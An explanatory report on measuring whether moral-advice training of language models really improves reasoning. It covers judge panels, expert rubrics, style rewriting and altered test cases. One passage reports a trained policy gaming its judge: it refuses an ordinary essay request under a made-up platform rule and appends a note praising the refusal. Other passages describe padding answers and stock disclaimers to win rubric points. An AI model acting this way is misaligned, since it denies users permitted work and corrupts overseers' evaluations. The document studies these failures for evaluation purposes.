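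Running a three-model panel throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each question. They then calculated how probable the same policy found those answers with the rubric and without it:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

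If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.7 with it, the gap is −0.2. The gap is normally negative, because answers written with the rubric in view are more probable when the model can see the rubric. It approaches zero as the policy learns to answer as if it had seen the rubric.

Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 or higher, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's own score was still at or near its highest when training ended, so it didn't indicate that the panel's score had peaked.

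This would be useful in moral training, where a developer may not trust any available judge. But the gap depends on the rubric and on how the policy interprets it. If the rubric requires compassion and the policy interprets that as stock reassurance, the gap will close as the policy learns to reassure everyone. The measure can help a developer decide when to stop training, but it can't show whether the rubric describes good advice.

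### The same judges without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues then asked whether answers that satisfied the rubric were better. The three panel models compared the original policy with the one trained with the strong judge on medical questions. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

On a seven-point scale, the judges without the rubric rated the trained policy's answers more complete (5.6, up from 4.6) but less accurate (4.0, down from 4.9) and much less concise (2.8, down from 5.7). The answers had almost tripled in length. The rubrics help explain these changes, because about 90% of their weight rewarded including something and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults. The policy met 26% of the criteria that rewarded a safety disclaimer before training and 60% after.

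However, the prompt for judging without a rubric favored concise answers. It asked for a separate conciseness score and told the judges that a short, accurate answer should beat a long list with several errors. A different prompt might have produced a smaller reversal. Still, the same three models reached opposite verdicts depending on their instructions, so a developer who changes the judge but keeps the rubric may miss the problem.

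A moral rubric could have the same effect. If it gives points for mentioning the promise, the girl, her parents, the friend's privacy and the limits of the adviser's knowledge, a policy can earn every point without deciding which of these considerations matters most.

### Judges from different families make the same mistakes

In Zhou's mathematics experiments, answers that fooled one judge often fooled judges from other model families. Two studies of judge panels suggest that this is a general problem.

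Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge, for example, whether one sentence followed from another. A hundred people had already labelled each item, and Kohli used their majority as the standard. If the average correlation between the judges' errors is r, a panel of k judges carries about as much information as this many independent ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

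Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. Even when all nine judges agreed, they contradicted the human majority 9% of the time.

More capable judges can be even less independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on RewardBench, a public test in which a judge picks the better of two replies. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. On a safety dataset, their accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

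On RewardBench, the errors of leading models from different developers were about as correlated (0.42 on average) as those of three Gemini models (0.40). Leading models' errors were much less correlated with those of small open models (0.07). Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading models raised the panel's effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority of all eleven was right slightly less often than the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok, so greater independence doesn't guarantee better verdicts.

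Neither study included moral dilemmas, which have no agreed labels for calculating such a correlation. Still, an outside judge's approval of a moral policy is weaker evidence than its disapproval. A Claude judge may confirm a gain that a GPT judge rewarded because both give higher scores to the same tone. The developer has a good reason to read the answers if the Claude judge rejects the gain.

### A policy that also fooled the stronger judge

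Reading the answers was essential in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. In the runs described earlier, gpt-oss-120b, the "gold-standard" judge, eventually gave the policies lower scores. In the main runs, the small Qwen3 judges had also learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. There, its scores for the policies kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

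The researchers inspected about 100 answers from a Llama policy trained this way and found the same trick in all of them. For example, when a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change in order to succeed, the policy refused, citing a platform rule against writing essays. It then marked the end of its response, added a note praising the refusal, and made up a rule that banned exactly this request. Adding warnings to the judge's prompt didn't stop gpt-oss-120b from rewarding the trick.

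The same policy also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. This ranked it above Gemini 2.5. A developer who relied on either outside judge would have believed that a small model had become an outstanding writer.

These judges were related. The small Qwen judge was trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, and GPT-4.1 comes from the same developer as gpt-oss-120b. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without that reasoning, the policies trained with those judges earned high scores only from them. So before treating a judge as independent, a developer needs to know which models' outputs it was trained on as well as who made it.

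### Rubrics written by philosophers

People can set the standard even when a model does the scoring. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote rubrics for 1,000 dilemmas, and a second expert reviewed each rubric. Each has at least 20 criteria, weighted from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). An answer gets full marks if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one.

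A rubric for the question about Saturday's drive might give 3 points for noticing that the friend has already refused and 2 for weighing the promise against the danger to the girl. It might subtract 3 points for suggesting that the user threaten him. An answer could get full marks whether it recommended warning the parents or keeping the secret.

The researchers tested whether their rubrics worked this way. For 30 dilemmas, six experts wrote good, middling and poor analyses that argued for an assigned conclusion, and five others wrote good analyses that argued for the opposite one. The scores distinguished the three levels of quality. The two sets of good analyses, which argued for opposite conclusions, scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55.

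That is encouraging for anyone who wants to measure moral reasoning without taking a side. Experts also seem able to apply the criteria consistently. When two of them independently marked whether models' answers met the criteria, their agreement was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The expert analyses were all about 500 words long, though, whereas a policy in training can write as much as it likes. Fewer than one criterion in ten has a negative weight, so longer answers have more chances to earn points and little to lose. *MoReBench* therefore includes a second score:

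length-corrected score = score × 1,000 / average length in characters

In the self-judged experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, answers became 38% longer. If the character count grew in proportion, the uncorrected score would also have to rise by 38% to keep the corrected score the same.

But this correction may only replace a bias toward long answers with a bias toward short ones. A policy that averages 60 points in 1,000 characters still scores 60, while one that averages 40 points in 500 characters scores 80, even though it covers a third less. Comparing answers of similar length avoids this problem.

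### When the rubric is at fault

A low score may also reflect a badly written rubric. According to the *MoReBench* instructions for experts, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include, not one particular line of argument. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, had GPT-5.4 check the 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas against this rule and rewrite those that broke it. Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed the changes. The two models changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

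Some of the original criteria were too narrow. In a case about someone reluctant to take medication, one criterion required the answer to say that habitually ignoring a therapist's advice sets a bad precedent. Many good answers wouldn't mention that. The new version requires the answer to consider the therapist's recommendation and the person's reasons for hesitating.

However, the 44% figure depends on which judge checks the criteria. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4 rejected 48% of the human-written criteria, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43% and Kimi K2.5 only 30%. All three rejected the same 24%. On average, they passed 81% of the criteria written by models and 60% of those written by people. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models follow the rule more closely than people do. That may be true, but model judges may also prefer criteria worded the way models would word them.

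A higher score also doesn't show that the new rubrics measure reasoning better. With the rewritten rubrics, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, which leaves little room to detect an improvement from training. Scoring the experts' deliberately poor analyses with these rubrics would show whether the rubrics still distinguish good reasoning from bad.

Some of the human criteria's strictness may be worth keeping. Zhu and Lazar also paired human and model criteria that made similar points, and models' answers met 81.4% of the human versions and 89.4% of the model versions. In a case about retracting a scientific paper, the human version required the answer to consider the legal consequences and explain how they affected its reasoning, while the model version required it only to acknowledge the legal risks. Explaining how a consideration affects the conclusion is much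 of what distinguishes reasoning from a list, although Zhu and Lazar object that the human criteria often test more than one thing at once.

Models can already produce such lists. When Zhu and Lazar asked LLaMA 3.2 3B to write its own rubrics, the rubrics covered 81% of the content of the human-written ones, although the model's ordinary answers scored only 54. They argue that a model may be able to identify a consideration that its answer leaves out. This seems right, and it means that training could raise a policy's score by getting it to mention more of the considerations it can already identify, without improving how it weighs them.

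### What ethicists could add

Ethicists who read the answers could check that weighing directly. They could notice when an argument includes the friend's refusal but gives it no weight. They are also used to recognising a good argument for a conclusion they reject.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) is a useful precedent, although the 590 people who assessed answers in its first experiment weren't ethicists. They compared pairs of answers written by language models or members of the public in response to moral scenarios, shown in balanced order. For each pair, they judged separately which answer was better at identifying the relevant features, weighing them, giving reasons, reaching a clear conclusion and noticing missing information. GPT-4o beat the human answers on every question except the one about conclusions, where only Llama 3.3 did, a difference that a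 single overall preference would have hidden.

On average, 72% of assessors chose the more popular answer in a pair. This is less agreement than it sounds, because if eight to twelve people chose at random, the more popular answer would still get a little over 60% of their votes on average.

The result also depends on the choice of cases. On ready-made scenarios, every model did at least as well as the human writers. When Kilov and colleagues wrote new scenarios with the relevant facts buried among irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than people at finding those facts. A test of moral advice should therefore require the policy to find the relevant facts itself, such as blackouts mentioned among details about a swimming competition.

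To check a gain from a same-family judge, ethicists would compare answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. Both versions of the policy could write to the same word limit, or the developer could use only pairs of similar length. Cutting the longer answers short wouldn't work, since that might remove their conclusions. A second comparison, of answers at their natural length, would show how much of the preference depends on the extra words.

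The ethicists should also give a reason for each choice. "It takes account of the refusal" is better evidence of improved reasoning than "it sounds more thoughtful", and another reader can check it. If the ethicists record their own verdict on the dilemma before reading the answers, the developer can see whether they prefer answers that agree with them. A gain is more convincing if ethicists who would keep the promise still prefer the trained policy's case for breaking it.

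The result should be reported with more than an average, which can hide how preferences vary between pairs. Suppose ten ethicists prefer the trained policy's answers half the time. They might split five to five on every pair, or they might all prefer the trained answer on half the pairs and the original on the rest. In the second case, training has improved some answers and damaged others. The number of pairs also matters. If the trained policy's answer is preferred in 60 of 100 independent pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, and halving that uncertainty takes about 400 pairs.

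Ethicists may still have their own tastes in style, and they can see an answer's style even when they don't know which version wrote it. Lay readers often prefer moral text written by models, and philosophers used to academic prose may favour an answer that sounds like it.

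## Checking a gain with altered texts and altered cases

A developer can also keep the same judge and change what it reads. If two versions of an answer make the same argument in different styles, any consistent gap between their scores comes from style. To test the policy instead of the judge, the developer can change one fact in the user's question, because the policy's advice should depend on only some of the facts.

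### Four versions of one answer

For the question about Saturday's drive, someone could write two arguments for warning the girl's parents. The sound one is that the friend has refused to stop, so the girl will be at risk unless her parents know. The unsound one relies on a claim the user never made, that the friend swore to give up driving and then broke his word. Both arguments support the same recommendation, because otherwise a judge that dislikes broken promises might seem to be responding to soundness. The writer then puts each argument into the judge's favoured style and into a plain one.

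Suppose the judge gives these scores:

| | Favoured style | Plain style |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Unsound argument | 7.5 | 5.0 |

The favoured style adds 2.0 points to the sound argument and 2.5 to the unsound one, an average of 2.25. Soundness adds 1.0 point in the favoured style and 1.5 in the plain one, an average of 1.25. The unsound argument in the favoured style therefore scores 1.0 point higher than the sound one in the plain style. An audit that compared only answers in the same style would miss this, because the judge scores the sound argument higher whenever the styles match.

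One dilemma is weak evidence, so the developer would repeat the test with many others and include arguments for keeping the secret. The developer would also have judges from other families score the same texts. Some judges spread their scores more widely than others, so the developer would compare the ratio of points for style to points for soundness, here 2.25/1.25 = 1.8, rather than the points themselves. If several related judges have a higher ratio than several unrelated ones of similar ability, that suggests a family effect.

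### Rewriting the answers in one style

A policy's real answers don't come in matched pairs, so the developer has to make the plain versions. Suppose the judge gives the starting policy's answers an average score of 6.0 and the trained policy's 7.5. Another model then rewrites both sets in the same plain style, and the averages fall to 5.2 and 5.5. The gain has shrunk from 1.5 points to 0.3.

The simplest interpretation is that style accounted for about 80% of the gain. The remaining 0.3 points may be chance, because if the gain varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 2 points, 100 questions give a margin of error of about 0.4. In the table above, soundness was worth more in the plain style than in the favoured one, so the developer should also rewrite both sets in the favoured style and see whether the remaining gain is similar.

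Rewriting can introduce errors. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style may have influenced the people who compared models' moral answers with human ones. They suggest, but didn't test, having models rephrase the human answers or humans rephrase the models' answers. Mahbub and Feng found that a judge's own paraphrases can even increase its bias, so the rewriting model should come from neither the policy's family nor the judge's.

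Rewording a text can also change its meaning. When Zhu and Lazar compared human criteria with similar model criteria, some of the human ones were more demanding because of a single word, such as "honestly". If a rewriting model dropped such a word from an answer, the developer might mistake a small change in content for a change in style.

A rewriting model may also add material. Zhu and Lazar compared rubrics written by models with rubrics written by humans. Among the points that appeared in only one set, 829 of the models' points concerned epistemic humility, such as admitting uncertainty, compared with 285 of the humans' points. If a rewriting model has the same tendency, it could add caveats to both sets of answers and hide a difference between them.

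The four versions from the first test can be used to check the rewriting model. When it rewrites the two favoured-style versions in plain style, their scores should fall to about 6.5 and 5.0, the scores of the plain versions. If the unsound argument scores 6.0 instead of 5.0, the model has probably repaired it.

### When a caveat is part of the advice

Caveats are the hardest part to rewrite correctly. A model told to remove hedging might delete the useful caveat about reporting the friend to the licensing authority, or turn it into "Do not report him." Either change removes moral content, so if the judge had given credit for the caveat, the developer would mistake that credit for a reward for style.

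To prevent this, someone could list each answer's facts, reasons, recommendations and specific doubts before rewriting it, then reject any version that drops or adds an item. Stock caveats wouldn't go on the list.

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) had models respond to moral dilemmas in their own words. Two judge models from different families then recorded which course of action each response chose. They agreed on 99.3% of the responses that both had scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the response had committed to a choice, not which choice it made. This suggests that models reducing an answer to its substance can extract the verdict reliably, but are less reliable where a caveat might leave the verdict open. Huang didn't test whether models preserve an answer's reasons, which is probably harder.

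### Changing a fact in the case

Rewriting can show that a gain doesn't depend on style, but the model may still be listing more considerations without weighing them any better. Changing the case tests the weighing. If the girl's mother were driving on Saturday and the friend were only a passenger, there would be much less reason to break the promise. If the girl were going to a chess tournament instead of a swimming competition, nothing important would change. People who disagree about whether to warn the parents can agree on both points, so the test has an expected result even though the dilemma has no agreed answer.

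The verdict may stay the same in both versions, because someone who would already keep the promise should just become more confident in that choice when the mother is driving. To detect this shift, the developer should sample many answers to each version and measure how often the policy recommends warning the parents.

*A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that matter morally. UAB Reporter (2026), a news service at one co-author's university, gives the example of a lie to one's spouse, which may be acceptable if it protects a surprise party but is no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday. Haas and colleagues propose giving each test question a range of such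 details, some morally relevant and some not, that testers can swap in.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning but has no stable commitments. If a policy has learned to please a judge this way, the judge could easily miss it when reading one answer at a time, but comparing answers to altered cases might reveal it.

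The test needs both relevant and irrelevant changes. Suppose that before training, a policy's advice shifts in the expected direction after 60% of relevant changes and shifts noticeably after 20% of irrelevant ones. After training, the figures are 45% and 5%. A developer who tested only irrelevant changes would see a large improvement in consistency. But the difference between the two figures is still 40 points, so the policy changes its advice less often without being better at telling which facts matter. This could be how the self-judged policy became more consistent without judging better.

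A shift in the expected direction isn't conclusive either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Haas and colleagues' concern that a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints. A new fact might prompt it to appeal to consequences instead of duties, and that switch could change the verdict. The explanations should therefore mention the changed fact and give it a sensible role.

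### Irrelevant emotion

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether irrelevant emotional context affects models' moral choices. They collected 30 short stories and 30 images, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. The stories described things like a picnic, getting ready for work, or a foul smell. They left out extreme events such as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from their usual duties.

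The main experiment put a story before each MoralChoice scenario and joined the two with the word "Later". It then measured how likely the model was to choose the action that followed a moral rule over the one that broke it, averaging over both orders of the options.

Their headline finding is that such distractors can shift moral judgments by more than 30%, even in unambiguous scenarios. This figure comes from comparing unpleasant stories with no story in one small model, Llama 3.2 3B. Pleasant and neutral stories also made this model less likely to follow the rule, so much of the effect may come from adding any text. Measured against neutral stories, the largest average drop for any model was a little over 10%. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, was mostly unaffected when judging other people's behaviour. A developer using this test should use neutral stories as the main comparison.

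Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it increased the effect in two of the model families. Letting them reason first reduced the effect in unambiguous scenarios but didn't eliminate it. In one case, Qwen3-4B reasoned that a bad experience with an untidy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood and influenced the decision. The model seems to have been predicting what the user would do rather than deciding what the user should do.

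*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that adding an emotion while keeping the action the same reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no moral judgments across seven models. But emotions can be relevant, such as when they show how badly someone has been hurt. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break a rule when the case included extra details about consequences, emotions or relationships. Some of this shift may be good judgment, since the consequences of keeping a rule can be a reason to break it. Shaw and colleagues concede that what counts as irrelevant is subjective. The developer should therefore have people with different moral views classify each change as relevant or irrelevant before testing, and drop the changes they disagree about.

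### Finding the relevant facts

Kilov and colleagues gave models cases with facts buried among irrelevant details, and several models missed those facts. To create the cases, the researchers chose 30 stories from an unpublished collection of 351 and had GPT-4o revise them, partly to remove morally loaded words that might hint at an answer. A moral philosopher picked the best 12. Laypeople, professional philosophers and six models then analysed the cases, and 586 other people compared the analyses two at a time.

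The estimates imply that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would beat laypeople at identifying the relevant facts in about 53% of comparisons on the first experiment's ready-made scenarios, but in only 41% on the new cases. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model also did significantly worse than laypeople on the new cases, while GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as laypeople. No model differed significantly from laypeople at drawing a clear conclusion, so a policy could draw a clear conclusion from the wrong facts.

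The professional philosophers did no better than the laypeople on any question. Perhaps their training gave them no advantage on everyday cases, or perhaps it did, but the people comparing the analyses couldn't recognise it.

The two experiments used different stories, and the models may have seen the published ones during training. The models' decline could therefore come from the unfamiliar cases, the irrelevant details, or both. To separate these explanations, a developer could write each new case both with and without the irrelevant details.

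Zhu and Lazar think that papers like these overstate the weakness of models' moral reasoning, but they accept that a model can handle structured dilemmas well and still fail when it has to work out what matters. Training on tidy dilemmas is least likely to improve this second ability, because the conflict is already stated.

### Reversing the question

The phrasing of a question should matter even less than irrelevant details. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models with people in a series of experiments. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the first experiment included 285 Americans, 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. They also tended to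 answer "no", even when the question was reversed so that a consistent answer would have been "yes".

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, in conflicts modelled on Reddit posts, reversing the question shifted responses by an average of 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models. The models chose to help others about half the time when helping required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. People chose to help about half the time in both cases.

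A policy with this bias might answer "no" both when the user asks whether to warn the girl's parents and when the user asks whether to stay silent. Each answer could come with a thoughtful explanation, so a judge that saw only one would have no reason to give it a low score.

Cheung and colleagues also compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned for chat showed both biases strongly, while the pretrained version and one tuned on data from psychology experiments did not. This suggests that training models to give answers people like can create these biases. Maier told Dolan that asking people to rate a model's answers isn't enough to detect them.

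Reversing the question once isn't enough either, because in a yes-or-no question the word "yes", its place in the list of options and the act of agreeing all occur together. Huang separated them in 1.35 million trials with ten recent models by varying the question, the order and the labels independently. On a scale where the largest possible bias is 1, GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed a bias of only 0.08 when Huang just reversed the question. With neutral labels such as A and B, it showed a bias of 0.42 towards agreeing with what the question proposed. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' responses were also highly sensitive to changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

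A more decisive policy can also hide its bias. Huang models the probability of choosing an action as

probability = σ((leaning ± bias) / width)

The framing of the question determines the sign of the bias, and σ converts the result into a probability. A smaller width means a more decisive model. Suppose a policy leans 0.4 towards warning the parents and the bias is 0.1. With a width of 0.3, it recommends warning them 84% of the time under one framing and 73% under the other. With a width of 0.05 and the same bias, both figures are above 99%. Training that makes a policy more decisive, as the self-judged training seemed to, can therefore reduce reversals without reducing the bias. To detect this, the developer should include cases where the policy is nearly undecided.

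### When a test becomes a target

These tests work best when the policy isn't rewarded for passing them. If the reward were based on rewritten answers, training would favour any habit that survives rewriting, such as naming every person affected. A policy rewarded for ignoring emotional stories might learn to skip whatever comes before "Later", or to disregard feelings altogether, and so miss that the girl is frightened of riding with the friend. A reward for finding hidden facts could teach it to mention every detail, and a reward for reversing its answer when the question is reversed could teach it to treat the two phrasings as a puzzle.

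Choosing between saved versions of the policy has the same effect, but milder. If twenty versions are equally good and the test's random errors are independent with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will exceed the true one by about 3.7 points on average. The developer should therefore use one set of cases to choose a version and another to report its quality.

Haas and colleagues recommend testing models on questions they haven't seen, designed so that a model can't do well by guessing what the tester wants to hear. Changing the names in an old dilemma wouldn't be enough, since the model may have learned the dilemma's structure. A new set of questions should also vary where the important fact appears and how the user asks for advice.

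### A short protocol

Before training, the developer scores the four versions of each argument with the training judge and with judges from other model families. The developer uses the same texts to check the rewriting model. The developer also estimates the exposure of the favoured habits, saves the starting policy's answers, and has people agree on the expected effect of each change to the cases. The developer keeps one set of altered cases sealed until the end.

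During training, the policy answers the same questions at regular intervals, such as every 25 steps. The developers score both the original and rewritten answers, track their length and recurring phrases, and test the policy on a small set of altered cases. They do not use any of these results in the reward.

After training, the developer opens the sealed cases and compares the starting policy with the chosen version. Assuming the reward rose, the likely interpretations are:

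| Gain after plain rewriting | Response to relevant changes | Response to irrelevant changes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly vanishes | No better | About the same | Style |
| Mostly remains | Better | Same or weaker | Reasoning |
| Partly vanishes | Better | Same or weaker | Both |
| Mostly remains | No better | About the same | More considerations listed, but no better weighing |
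| Any result | Weaker | Weaker | A more rigid policy |

The developer should decide before training how large a change counts as "better" or "mostly". In the invented example, a remaining gain of 0.3 points with no improvement on the altered cases would indicate mainly a change in style. If the answers to the sealed cases also clearly improved, the same gain would indicate a change in both style and substance, and the developer would have reason to ask ethicists to compare the answers blind.
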